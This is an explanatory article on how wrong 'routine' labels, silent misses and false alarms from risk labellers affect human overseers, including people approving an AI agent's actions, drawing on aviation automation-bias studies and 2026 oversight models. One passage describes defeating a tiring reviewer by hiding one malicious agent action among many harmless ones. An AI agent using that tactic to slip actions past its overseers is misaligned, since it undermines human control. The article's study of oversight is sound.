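# False Reassurance and False Alarms in Risk Explanations for Human Overseers

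## A wrong "routine" label, a missing warning and a false alarm

False reassurance and false alarms are two ways an automated risk judgement can mislead the person who acts on it. Many people who supervise machines work with such judgements. For example, a cockpit computer announces an engine fire, screening software marks a suspicious patch on an X-ray, or an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks for a user, such as editing files or sending mail) asks permission for a step labelled "low risk". These judgements are meant to direct scarce human attention to the few cases that need it, and a wrong judgement misdirects that attention.

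This invented example compares the possible errors. A small firm lets an AI agent tidy its file storage, and an employee must approve every deletion. The agent asks to delete a folder named "archive_old". The folder holds the only copy of last year's invoices, so deleting it would be harmful, but its name doesn't indicate this. The employee can check the folder's contents before answering.

Suppose the firm has no checking software. The employee sees the folder's name and two buttons, and may or may not look inside. The **no-label baseline** is how overseers perform on the same items with no aid. Now suppose the firm has a program that warns about dangerous requests. The employee knows that it is running, and no warning appears. This is a **silent miss**, a harmful item on which a working aid displays nothing. If the program instead prints the word "routine" beside the request, that is **false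 reassurance**, an explicit statement that a harmful item is safe or routine. Later the agent asks to delete a cache of thumbnail images, which the system rebuilds by itself, and the program marks that request "dangerous". This is a **false alarm**, a warning on a harmless item. The immediate harm is the time the employee spends finding out that nothing is at stake.

The employee here is the **overseer**, the person who can approve, stop or inspect what an automated system does or recommends. The checking program is the **labeller**. Its output is a **risk explanation**, a label, score or short text that indicates how risky an item is, with or without reasons. **Scrutiny** is the checking the overseer does before deciding. Experimenters can measure it by time spent, items opened or tests run. The **catch rate** is the share of harmful items that the overseer stops or reports. **Prevalence**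 is the share of all items that are harmful. If four in every thousand deletion requests would destroy something the firm needs, prevalence is 0.4 per cent.

### Worse than silence, or worse than a false alarm?

Comparing a wrong "routine" label with no warning requires different evidence from comparing it with a false alarm. The first comparison keeps the item fixed. The invoices are in the folder and the right answer is to refuse in both cases, so any difference in the catch rate comes from the label. The second comparison changes both the item and the label. A wrong "routine" label lets a harmful deletion through, while a false alarm holds up a harmless one, so the catch rate alone cannot show which error is worse. That also requires judging how much worse it is to lose an archive than to waste five minutes, and counting how often each occurs.

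A wrong "routine" label can do more damage than a missing warning if the program has three possible outputs. When it warns about some requests, labels others "routine" and leaves the doubtful ones blank, "routine" is stronger evidence of safety than a blank, and a sensible overseer will check less when it appears. If the program instead prints "routine" on exactly those requests where it would otherwise have displayed nothing, the label and the blank carry the same information, and an employee who knows how the program works should draw the same conclusion from either. People may still treat them differently, because a blank can leave them wondering whether the program examined the request at all, though only an experiment can show how much that matters.

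Studies also need to compare both errors with a baseline in which people work without the aid. A wrong "routine" label might lead to a lower catch rate than silence only because the silent aid made people more careful than they would have been alone. In that case, the label removed that extra care but did not make people perform worse than they would have alone.

Most studies measure only one of these contrasts. For instance, some of the best-known simulated-flight experiments compared people whose aid stayed silent with people who had no aid, but did not test an explicit "all clear".

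### The established terms

Much of the vocabulary comes from research on aviation. In *Humans and automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse of automation (relying on it too much) from disuse (neglecting it). They named false alarms as a common cause of disuse. They argued that false alarms often arise because designers set the trade-off between false alarms and omissions without considering the base rate of the danger, or how common it is.

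In the same decade, Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues, working on simulated flight, coined the term **automation bias** for the tendency to use an automated cue in place of one's own checking. Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA on five studies, describes two kinds of mistake it can cause. An **omission error** is missing a problem because the aid did not point it out. A **commission error** is acting on a wrong instruction or finding from the aid, even though other available information contradicts it.

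Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), added two terms for the behaviour behind these mistakes. **Compliance** means responding when the aid warns, and **reliance** means not checking when the aid is silent or reports that all is well. An overseer worn down by false alarms might stop complying with warnings but still treat silence as safe.

An earlier experiment by Meyer, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), had suggested the split. Students looked for a visual signal using a simple warning indicator, which was informative for some of them and not for others. They only partly adjusted to its quality, and kept responding to uninformative warnings until the end. These warnings were hardest to ignore when they were part of the display the students were judging. A risk label inside an approval prompt is placed in much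 the same way.

The term "reliance" covers responses to both a "routine" label and the absence of a warning, which makes it hard to use when comparing the two. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) first describes reliance as taking no action when a system indicates that "things are OK", then equates undue reliance with failing to act when no warning appears. *Measures of Reliance and Compliance in Aided Visual Scanning* has a definition that mentions only the absence of an alert. The terms "omission error" and "commission error" don't separate the two cases either. The employee who approves the deletion because of the word "routine" makes a commission error by acting on a wrong finding, but also an omission error by missing a problem that the aid did not point out. A published count of omission or commission errors is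 therefore hard to interpret without knowing what was on the screen.

### Not looking, or looking and discounting

The usual explanation is that false reassurance does harm by lowering the employee's estimate of the risk. Before seeing a label, the employee has a rough sense of how often requests like this one go wrong, say one time in fifty. The word "routine" lowers that to perhaps one in a thousand. Opening the folder still takes two minutes, but that no longer seems worthwhile, so the employee skips it and never sees the invoices that would have shown the label was wrong. Unless someone soon notices that the invoices are missing, nothing in the employee's experience contradicts the label, and the employee accepts the next "routine" label a little more readily.

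A missing warning can have the same effect. Alberdi and colleagues map the causes of omission errors among users of alerting software. They point out that users correctly learn to associate having no prompt with having no problem, and then search less. They call this normative reliance, because a rational person would do it too. For the same reason, they distrust the word "complacency", which blames the user's character. Looking less at items that a good aid has not flagged may be a sound policy, even though it sometimes leads users to miss problems.

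A rival account places the failure later, after the employee has opened the folder and seen the invoices. The employee explains them away, assuming that the program has checked and there must be another copy somewhere. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed research on complacency and automation bias and listed this discounting of contrary evidence as one route to commission errors. They also included failing to look at the evidence and looking at it without taking it in.

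These accounts predict different measurements. If people stop looking, scrutiny and the catch rate both fall, but if they look and discount what they see, the catch rate can fall while scrutiny stays the same. The remedies also differ. Showing the folder's contents in the approval prompt should help an employee who would not have opened the folder, but do little for one who has already seen the invoices and dismissed them.

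Skitka tried to separate the two by removing the need to look. In three studies, students read about an emergency in which a computer and the ordinary gauges disagreed. The text gave the reliability of each source as a percentage, and the students chose which to follow. On average, they showed almost no preference for the computer, although they should have if people discount other evidence in favour of automation. On a scale from +1 (always the computer) to −1 (always the gauges), the average was 0.01 for a story about a failing aircraft engine, −0.01 for an overheating car and 0.04 for a nuclear reactor. When one source was more reliable than the other in the aircraft story, most students followed the better one.

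The reactor story also contained something close to false reassurance. For half the participants, the gauges showed the core overheating while the computer, when manually asked to check again, reported that all systems were fine. These participants leaned towards the gauges, with an average of −0.38. For the other half, the computer recommended shutdown while the gauges read normal, and they leaned towards the computer, with an average of 0.36. People tended to follow whichever source indicated a need for action, and did so more strongly when inaction might endanger the public.

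This is decent evidence for the explanation that people fail to look, though it has weaknesses. Reading a gauge on paper takes no effort, and overseers at work seldom see a figure for how often the labeller is right. Individuals also differed in ways the averages don't show. In the aircraft story, the students fell into two clusters, one favouring the computer and the other the gauges, so some people may well discount evidence that others would act on.

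The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger randomised experiment, in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. This is consistent with people saving themselves work, although the extra effort was in fixing an error rather than finding one. Participants with a favourable attitude towards AI also made fewer corrections, which either account could explain. The report defines automation bias as over-reliance on automated outputs while "discounting contradictory information", which is closer to the second account.

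Alberdi and colleagues describe another way a missing warning can affect an overseer, which fits neither account well. The overseer notices something mildly suspicious but lets it pass because the aid has not flagged it, when the same person working without the aid would have acted out of caution. They call this a raised diagnostic threshold. It can be reasonable where an organisation can handle only a limited number of refusals or referrals, because an overseer who acts on the aid's extra warnings must then act on fewer other cases.

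False alarms can also cause misses in a different way. Ruling each one out leaves less time for the rest of the search, and people take a true warning less seriously when it appears among obviously false ones. On this view, a false alarm on the thumbnail cache does more harm than wasting five minutes of the employee's time, because the employee may later click quickly past a correct "dangerous" label. Any comparison with false reassurance that counts only the wasted time will understate the harm of false alarms.

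Current policy mostly treats these errors together as automation bias. Bengio and colleagues, whose report informs governments but does not recommend policies, conclude that the size and persistence of this bias vary with the task, the interface and the user's accountability. They list accurate expectations of the system and slower, more deliberate thinking as possible remedies. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on the systems' output. After the amendment described in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026), this duty applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

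## Calculating which error costs more

A firm can use seven numbers to estimate whether a labeller will help its overseers. Three describe the requests and the labeller: the prevalence p, the share m of harmful items that the labeller misses, and the share f of harmless items on which it raises a false alarm. The other four are catch rates, the share of harmful items that overseers catch in each condition. The rate is d0 when they work with no aid, dA when the labeller raises an alarm, dR when it wrongly prints "routine", and dS when it wrongly stays silent.

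### The break-even miss rate

Consider only the harmful items. On a share 1 − m of them the labeller raises an alarm, which lifts the chance of a catch from d0 to dA. On the remaining share m it prints "routine", which lowers the chance from d0 to dR. The labels help on balance when the catches gained exceed the catches lost:

(1 − m)(dA − d0) > m(d0 − dR)

Moving every term that contains m to one side turns this into a limit on the miss rate:

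m < (dA − d0) / (dA − dR)

The right-hand side is the **break-even miss rate**. It equals the improvement that an alarm brings over working alone, divided by the gap in performance between an overseer who has seen an alarm and one who has seen a wrong "routine". Overseers who already do well alone gain little from alarms, so even a labeller with few misses can do them net harm. For a labeller that prints nothing instead of "routine", dS replaces dR.

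Prevalence does not affect whether the gains exceed the losses, because doubling the number of harmful items doubles both. It does matter when false alarms are counted, because those occur on harmless items.

### An example with 10,000 requests

Radiology experiments have measured some of these catch rates, but invented figures make the arithmetic easier to follow. Suppose the firm's AI agent makes 10,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, and the labeller raises an alarm on 90 of the harmful ones and misses 10. Let d0 = 0.60, dS = 0.35, dR = 0.20 and dA = 0.90.

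| What the overseer sees | Caught of the 90 the labeller detects | Caught of the 10 it misses | Total caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Alarms, otherwise silence | 81 | 3.5 | 84.5 |
| Alarms, otherwise "routine" | 81 | 2 | 83 |
| Alarms, otherwise "routine", with dA down to 0.70 | 63 | 2 | 65 |

With these numbers, when the labeller misses a harmful request, a wrong "routine" is worse than silence, and silence is worse than having no labeller. Overall, though, either kind of labeller is better than none. Compared with no labeller, explicit labels lead overseers to catch four fewer of the ten missed requests but 27 more of the other 90. A labeller that marks requests "routine" would have to miss about 43% of harmful requests before it stopped helping, and one that stays silent would have to miss about 55%.

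If only catches counted, the best labeller would raise an alarm on every request, because it would miss nothing. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) makes the same point about checking in general: if false alarms carry no penalty, rejecting every item catches every error. The comparison therefore has to include the time false alarms take. If f is 5%, the labeller raises 495 false alarms on the 9,900 harmless requests, and only about 15% of all its alarms are real. At three minutes each, the false alarms take about 25 hours. The wrong "routine" labels lead to four fewer catches, so the two kinds of error lose equal time if a harmful deletion takes about six hours to put right. The wrong "routine" labels lose more time if it takes a full working day, and the false alarms lose more if it takes one hour.

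That comparison leaves out any effect of false alarms on how overseers respond to true ones, which experimenters have studied by varying whether an aid's errors are misses or false alarms. Suppose overseers who find that more than five alarms in six are false begin to click past them, and dA falls from 0.90 to 0.70. Total catches then drop from 83 to 65, and this loss of 18 is more than four times the loss from the wrong "routine" labels. Each wrong "routine" label still loses more than each false alarm (0.4 of a catch, compared with less than 0.04), but there are only ten such labels.

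The break-even miss rate also falls, from 43% to 20%, and if dA dropped below about 0.64, the firm would do better without a labeller. These results depend on the false-alarm rate. If that rate were 0.5%, there would be about 50 false alarms, nearly two thirds of all alarms would be real, and overseers would have much less reason to ignore an alarm.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates AI checks on US food-assistance payments, and its results support the same conclusion. In the simulation, staff handle the cases that the AI flags and review the rest as usual. With a less sensitive AI, 25 jurisdictions reached the target for payment errors. When staff instead corrected only 60% of the real errors flagged to them, down from 80%, 24 did. The difference is small, but it has a clear cause, because unflagged cases still went through ordinary review while flagged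 ones got no second look. The ordinary review kept dS close to d0, so a missing flag did fairly little harm.

### Reviewers who tire

The catch rate after an alarm can also fall because the overseer is tired. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a system in which a language model scores each of a coding agent's actions for risk from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold run automatically, and the rest go to a human reviewer for approval. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to a set number of reviews, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further review, to a minimum of 20%.

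Safety in this model first rises and then falls as more actions go to the reviewer. Sending more actions means fewer dangerous ones run unreviewed, but sending too many wears out the reviewer, who then approves dangerous actions. If the reviewer stays fresh for 25 reviews, the best policy sends 64% of actions for approval and lets 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when every action is sent. If the reviewer stays fresh for 50 reviews, the best policy sends 72% and lets 22% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 39% when every action is sent.

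This is a model, not a human study, and Turan states that the rise and fall follow directly from the assumed fatigue. The 64% figure would not apply to ordinary work, because Turan deliberately chose 125 hard actions and judged 83 of them to need approval or blocking. If only 1% of actions needed approval or blocking, the best share to send would probably be far lower.

Turan took the idea of a tiring reviewer from *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026), which used a different accuracy curve. Its simulated expert improves before tiring, in one example going from 80% to 95% accuracy and then falling towards 50%. Zhang and colleagues based the curve's general shape on psychological research but did not measure it on people reviewing AI decisions.

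Fatigue and distrust need different remedies. The reviewer in Turan's simulation tires as much from true alarms as from false ones, so more accurate alarms reduce fatigue only if there are also fewer of them. An attacker can exploit this fatigue by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. When the reviewer had a capacity of 25 reviews and a cautious guard sent 88% of routine actions for approval, adding 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40% chance of success. When the guard sent only 26%, the attack never succeeded with fewer than about 100 harmless actions.

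### Weak points in the arithmetic

The break-even formula uses a single unaided catch rate for all harmful items. That is safe only if the labeller's misses are no harder for people to catch than the items it detects. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) lists a closely related condition among the field's standard assumptions, namely that human and AI judgements are independent once the true answer is fixed. This condition will often fail because the same cue, such as a folder called "archive_old", can mislead both a program and a person.

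Suppose unaided overseers would catch only 2 of the labeller's 10 misses, along with 58 of the other 90 requests. They still catch 60 in all, and the labels still raise the total to 83. But the wrong "routine" labels now cause no extra misses, because overseers catch only two of those ten requests with or without them. An experimenter who compared dR on those ten requests with d0 on all 100 would blame the word "routine" for misses that the folder names caused.

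Shared evidence can cause a further problem if the overseer treats the label as independent evidence. Suppose the folder's name alone makes the odds ten to one that deletion is safe. If the labeller has read only the name, its "routine" label adds no new information. An employee who counts it as new evidence multiplies ten by ten, gets odds of a hundred to one, and becomes much too confident. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) model this double-counting in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. They find that when the evidence overlaps moderately, a weak AI makes people less accurate than they would be alone, so withholding its advice is better.

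*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) extends the same team's model. If a person fully trusts the AI and ignores the overlap between its evidence and their own, a more capable AI can make them less accurate once more than half of its evidence duplicates theirs, and some distrust then protects them. The team fitted the model to data from 643 people answering multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's help. This help raised their accuracy by 21 percentage points, even though they gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. The team could clearly estimate how much participants trusted the AI, but not whether they noticed the overlap, so the data are weak evidence that people double-count shared evidence in practice.

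The catch rates may also change when the labeller does. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) models a worker who checks AI drafts only for as long as the expected benefit justifies the time. In its illustration, where a missed defect wastes 600 minutes, checking stops being worthwhile when fewer than about 0.85% of drafts are defective. In the 10,000-request example, a request has a 1 in 100 chance of being harmful before it is labelled and about a 1 in 940 chance once it is labelled "routine", so under that threshold the employee should check an unlabelled request but not a "routine" one. Above the threshold, a worker who knows the error rate checks more carefully as drafts get worse, so the share of drafts that go out with a defect stays constant. A firm that measures dR with a labeller that misses 10% therefore can't assume the same value for one that misses 43%. This makes the break-even rate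 a rough guide.

The time saved by "routine" labels should count in their favour. The labeller correctly marks 9,405 harmless requests "routine", and if the label saves nine and a half seconds on each, it makes up for the 25 hours lost to false alarms. Overseers may spend the saved time on flagged requests. If they do, the "routine" labels contribute to the high catch rate after an alarm, and removing them would lower that rate.

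Counting catches also treats every harmful action as equally bad. Suppose 95 of the 100 harmful deletions take an hour each to reverse, and the other five are permanent and lose 500 hours each. If all five are among the labeller's ten misses, unaided overseers catch 60 deletions and let through two permanent and 38 reversible ones, for a loss of 1,038 hours. With the labels, they catch 83 but let through four permanent and 13 reversible ones, for a loss of 2,013 hours.

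Such weights alone can decide the policy. Turan counts letting a catastrophic action run as 50 times as bad as a false alarm. At that ratio, before accounting for fatigue, the best-scoring policy was to send almost everything to the reviewer.

### When to show an AI prediction

A firm that measured all these rates for one labeller would have to measure them again for each new way of presenting the labeller's output. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) proposes a sufficient-statistic approach to avoid this. The designer measures one curve, V(x), the chance that a person decides correctly after seeing an AI prediction of x. The predictions must be calibrated, meaning that 70% of the statements rated 70% likely to be true are true.

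A designer can use the curve to make two choices. The first is whether to automate a case. An AI that rates a statement 90% likely to be true will be right 90% of the time if it decides alone. The designer should automate such cases if people who see that prediction are right less often, say 80% of the time, and otherwise leave them to people. The second choice, for the cases left to people, is whether to show exact predictions or blur them, for example by showing both 40% and 60% as "50%". The designer should show the exact figures if people do better with them on average.

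Agarwal and colleagues estimated the curve from 1,501 people who each judged 30 factual statements with predictions from GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024. When the AI was completely unsure, people were right 62% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from the AI alone. When it rated a statement below 33% or above 69% likely to be true, people did worse than if they had followed it. The researchers then used the curve to predict how five designs would perform and tested them on new participants. Accuracy was 68.9% with no AI information, 72.3% with every prediction shown and 72.5% with predictions reduced to three levels. Automating the cases where the AI was confident raised accuracy to 74.9% if people saw the predictions on the rest, and 74.7% if they did not. All five results were within 1.6 percentage points of the forecasts.

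Designers can also use the curve to plan for a better AI without a new experiment. With predictions from GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that the best design would leave 13.9% of statements to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o. That design's advantage over letting the AI decide everything would shrink from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4.

The experiment also shows that people can scrutinize less without making many more errors. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when it was unsure. Yet the researchers estimate that showing people the AI's predictions barely reduced the quality of the information they found themselves. The clearest drop was on statements the AI rated less than 25% likely to be true, where that information became 2.7 percentage points less likely to point to the right answer.

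When harms are rare, the designer has to give missed harms extra weight, which the method allows. Otherwise, if 1% of requests are harmful, an overseer who approves everything scores 99% accuracy. V(x) also averages over cases where a confident prediction is right and cases where it is wrong, so it doesn't reveal dR.

A more basic limit is the assumption that people respond only to the probability a signal conveys, not to its wording. If that were true, a "routine" label and a silence that conveyed the same probability would produce the same catch rate, and dR would equal dS. Agarwal and colleagues presented every signal as a percentage to avoid effects of wording, so their experiment can't show whether the word "routine" does more harm than silence.

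## Flight simulators: crews whose warning aid stayed silent

Whether a wrong "routine" label is worse than silence depends on how much harm silence does. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) measured this in *Does automation bias decision-making?* by giving people the same simulated flight task with and without an aid that monitored the instruments. Skitka's report to NASA describes the experiment in detail.

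### Six events that the aid did not announce

Eighty students flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes each. The screen had four parts. In one, the student used a joystick to keep a symbol of the aircraft lined up with a moving circle. This task demanded the most constant attention. Another part showed a map, and the student pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a coloured marker. A third showed four gauges. When a gauge entered its red zone, the student had to press the matching button. When three did so together, the student had to press a reset button. An ignored gauge returned to normal after ten seconds.

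For half the students, the fourth part of the screen displayed messages from an automated monitoring aid, which announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told these students that the aid could miss events or give faulty information, but that the gauges and map were always accurate. The other half had no aid.

The flights contained 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them, and on another six it gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. It handled the other 88 correctly.

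| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 6 that the aid did not announce | 41% missed | 3% missed |
| 6 with a wrong instruction from the aid | 65% followed | (no instruction to follow) |
| 88 that the aid announced correctly | 94% correct | 82% correct |
| All 100 | 89% correct | 84% correct |

Students therefore caught about 59% of the unannounced events with the aid and 97% without it. The NASA report's discussion gives 65% for the aided group, but that doesn't match its average of 2.44 misses in six. Only one student followed none of the wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

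The aid still helped overall, with the aided group's average total five responses higher than the unaided group's. The aided group gained about 11 responses where the aid was right, but lost about two where it was silent and four where it was wrong. According to the article's abstract, students without the aid outperformed those with it. That is true of the events the aid got wrong, but not of all 100 events combined.

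The experimenters scored the events in different ways, so these rates can't be used directly in the break-even formula. Any button press counted as noticing on the six unannounced events, but the response had to be correct on the other 88. This may be partly why unaided students seem to have done so much better on the six.

### What the comparison isolates

Both groups faced the same six events with the same accurate gauges in view, and neither saw a message about them. Hard events or generally careless students can't explain the gap, because both would have affected the unaided group too. Working with an aid that was usually right but gave no alert for these events was enough to push people well below the no-label baseline, even without a message that all was well.

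For the same reason, the experiment can't show how much an explicit reassurance would add. That would take a third group, whose aid displayed "all gauges normal" during the six events. Students followed 65% of the aid's wrong instructions and missed only 41% of the unannounced events, but this difference doesn't measure the effect of reassurance, because the wrong instructions told students to act, whereas false reassurance tells people that they don't need to. In a follow-up experiment with the same task, one kind of wrong instruction was a false alarm, which reported that a gauge was in the red zone when it was not. The 65% is therefore better evidence of how readily people act on false alarms than of how a wrong "routine" would affect them.

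The result may also overstate how much a silent warning aid harms approval work. Nothing in the flight task drew a student's eye to a gauge that had drifted into the red, so a student who had stopped scanning was likely to miss it. An employee approving an AI agent's deletions has to answer every request, so they know there is a decision to make even if they don't open the folder.

### Were the students being reasonable?

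One can object that the students relied on the aid about as much as was reasonable. They knew it was imperfect, but it failed to announce only six events in 67 minutes, or one every 11 minutes. Students without the aid had an event to find about every 40 seconds, so scanning the gauges turned up an event far more often for them. Missing an event also hurt nobody. Since constant checking had so little benefit, leaving most of it to the aid could be the normative reliance that Alberdi and colleagues describe.

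Checking the gauges took little effort, and the students gained little by giving it up. The gauges were on the same screen, and the unaided group watched them while doing the same joystick task. Giving up the checks might have been sensible if the aided students had used their spare attention to steer better, but their tracking was not significantly better than the unaided group's. Both groups also rated the task as equally difficult and reported equal effort.

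On average, the students underrated the aid, estimating that it announced 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. People who believe that an aid misses almost one event in five have good reason to keep looking for events themselves. Skitka also found that students who felt the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds, which suggests that some had left the job to the aid without considering how likely it was to be wrong.

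The reply shows that the students could have caught more with little extra effort, though perhaps not that they were irrational. Either way, the catch rate fell, and a firm that installs a labeller has to plan for that even if its employees have good reasons for checking less. The objection is stronger as a warning against applying the 41% elsewhere, because overseers might check more if the aid missed more events or if a miss could kill someone.

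### Professional pilots and a false engine fire

Pilots have more training than students and stronger habits of checking. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of highly computerised aircraft fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Like the students, the pilots missed events that the automation did not point out. According to Aviation Today's *Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the student experiment was the first to directly compare flying with and without an aid, so the pilot study can't show how many events the pilots would have caught alone.

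The pilots flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. During the flight, the alerting display showed a false engine fire message. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators of a fire were available, but nearly all the pilots shut down the engine anyway. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

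Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, reports that pilots justified the shutdown by recalling several other signs of fire, none of which had been present. She calls this phantom memory. The pilots may have looked at the other indicators and seen what they expected, or they may never have looked and filled in the gap later. We can't tell which from their recollections, which is a good reason to measure scrutiny by what people open or test rather than by what they remember checking.

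The engine fire also shows that a false alarm can do more than take up an overseer's time. If the overseer acts on it without checking, the unnecessary action can itself do harm, here the loss of a working engine. The design of the aid seems to affect how often this happens. Aviation Today mentions a study by other researchers in which 25% of pilots with traditional paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews whose equipment sensed the problem automatically.

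### Experience, a second person, training and accountability

More experienced pilots were, if anything, more prone to omission errors. Mosier argues that experience can lead pilots to see what they expect to see.

A second crew member did not solve the problem either. In a study published in 2001, Mosier and colleagues tested professional crews of two, and both the errors and the phantom memories of a fire persisted. No pilots flew alone in that study, so it could not measure the effect of the second person. Skitka made that comparison with 144 students, who flew the earlier task either alone or in pairs. On average they missed 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions, and pairs did no better than individuals.

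This is weaker evidence against a second reviewer than it looks. The student co-pilots were responsible for monitoring but also had to solve 75 two-digit multiplication problems. A co-pilot who only had to monitor might have caught more.

The same experiment tested training and an on-screen reminder. One group of students was told only that they could verify the aid's instructions, a second was told that they must, and a third learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. The third group followed 2.59 wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 in the first group and 3.31 in the second. The reminder, which added the word "Verify" to every instruction, made no difference. No form of training reduced the number of events that students missed when the aid did not announce them, a result that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also report in their published account.

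A likely reason is that a wrong instruction shows people when and where to check. A student who has learned to distrust the aid can read "gauge in red zone" and look at the gauge. Silence gives no such cue, so the student has to keep scanning everything for the rare problem the aid has missed. If so, training might help more against a wrong "routine" label than against a missing warning, because the label is attached to a particular item, though these experiments did not test this.

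Mosier and colleagues found no significant effect from making some pilots accountable for their performance. But pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. This second finding is a correlation, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. An employer can't assume that telling people they are responsible will make them check more often.

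Time pressure also affects how pilots handle conflicting indications. In a 2007 study that Mosier describes, pilots who met such conflicts took longer, looked at more information and double-checked more of it. When they had to diagnose the problem quickly, they searched less thoroughly, missed relevant information and were less accurate. So pilots do respond to a contradiction when they notice it and have time to follow it up.

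### Northwest Airlines Flight 255

On 16 August 1987, a Northwest Airlines DC-9-82 crashed just after takeoff from Detroit, killing 154 of the 155 people on board and two on the ground. The crew had not extended the flaps and slats, the movable surfaces that give a wing enough lift at low speed. The aircraft had a system to warn of this mistake, but the cockpit recording contains no such warning. AOPA's *Calm in chaos* explains that the system should have sounded a horn for one second, followed by a voice naming the part at fault, such as "flaps" or "slats".

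The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1988) gives the probable cause as the crew's failure to use the taxi checklist, which included checking the flaps and slats. It lists the loss of electrical power to the warning system as a contributing factor. Flight data showed that nobody had moved the flap handle from its retracted position. The investigators traced the power loss to one circuit breaker but could not determine how it happened. The board's *Northwest Airlines Flight 255, McDonnell Douglas DC-9-82, N312RC* (1988) finds that the aircraft struck a light pole it would have cleared by 500 feet with the slats alone extended.

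We can only infer whether the crew was counting on the warning. The system had apparently worked earlier that day. In its recommendation letter, the NTSB (1988) cites testimony from another Northwest pilot, who rode in the cockpit from Detroit to Saginaw two flights before the crash, that the system worked after landing there. The crew therefore had no obvious reason to think it had failed. But the Board did not find that they skipped the checklist because they expected a machine to catch the mistake.

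A professor of management sciences raised the idea that pilots come to depend on such warnings when he testified to the investigation about research on cockpit automation in general. He described a "primary backup inversion", in which human vigilance, meant to be the main safeguard, becomes the backup to the machine. His example was the altitude alert. Procedures require one pilot to call out when the aircraft is 1,000 feet from its assigned altitude, and the alert sounds at 700 feet in case they forget. He testified that, in practice, pilots wait for the alert before saying "a thousand to go".

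That could describe what happened in Detroit, but there are other explanations in the record. The airport had just changed the direction of its take-offs, the first officer had to look up whether the aircraft was light enough for the new runway, and the captain missed a turn while taxiing. Any of these could have interrupted the routine. The crew had also been informal with other checklists that evening. Unlike the student experiment, an accident provides no comparison without the warning system, so nobody can know whether the crew would have set the flaps if the aircraft hadn't had one.

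The accident also differs from the experiment because the warning system had no power, whereas the students' aid was working but missed particular events. A crew that hears nothing can't tell a dead system from one that has found no fault. The same combination recurred in Madrid in 2008, when a Spanair MD-82 took off without flaps or slats and with an inoperative warning system (Lacagnina, 2012). After the Detroit crash, the NTSB had recommended modifying this family of aircraft so that an existing "fail" light in the cockpit would come on when the warning system was dead.

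## Experiments that vary the direction of the aid's error

The aid in the student flight experiment missed six events and gave six wrong instructions, so every student who used it encountered both kinds of error. That design can't show which kind has more effect on how people treat an aid. To find out, researchers give some people an aid that misses problems and others an aid that raises false alarms, with the same number of errors in each.

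### Two aids that were right 60% of the time

In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006), a technical report that became a journal article in 2007, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley gave 32 students two tasks of equal priority. At the top of the screen, the student used a joystick to control a ball that kept drifting towards the edge of a box. Below it was a gauge that the researchers had deliberately made hard to read. The student had to work out its value and press a key if it left a permitted range, such as 5,500 plus or minus 800. This failure happened on half of the 80 trials, which lasted 30 seconds each.

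Some students had no aid, and the others had one of three aids that gave a spoken alert when they detected a failure. The first aid was perfect. The second announced all 40 failures but also raised 32 false alarms. The third raised no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Both imperfect aids were right on 60% of trials, and the researchers told the students which way their aid would err.

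| | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid prone to false alarms | Aid prone to misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling failures from normal readings (0 = guessing) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Average time to report a failure | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |

On both measures, students whose aid was prone to false alarms did worse than students with no aid. Those whose aid was prone to misses did not differ significantly from the unaided group.

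The false alarms reduced compliance. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid took 1.69 seconds to respond even to true alarms, probably because they checked the gauge first. Students with the miss-prone aid responded to its alarms in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as those with the perfect aid.

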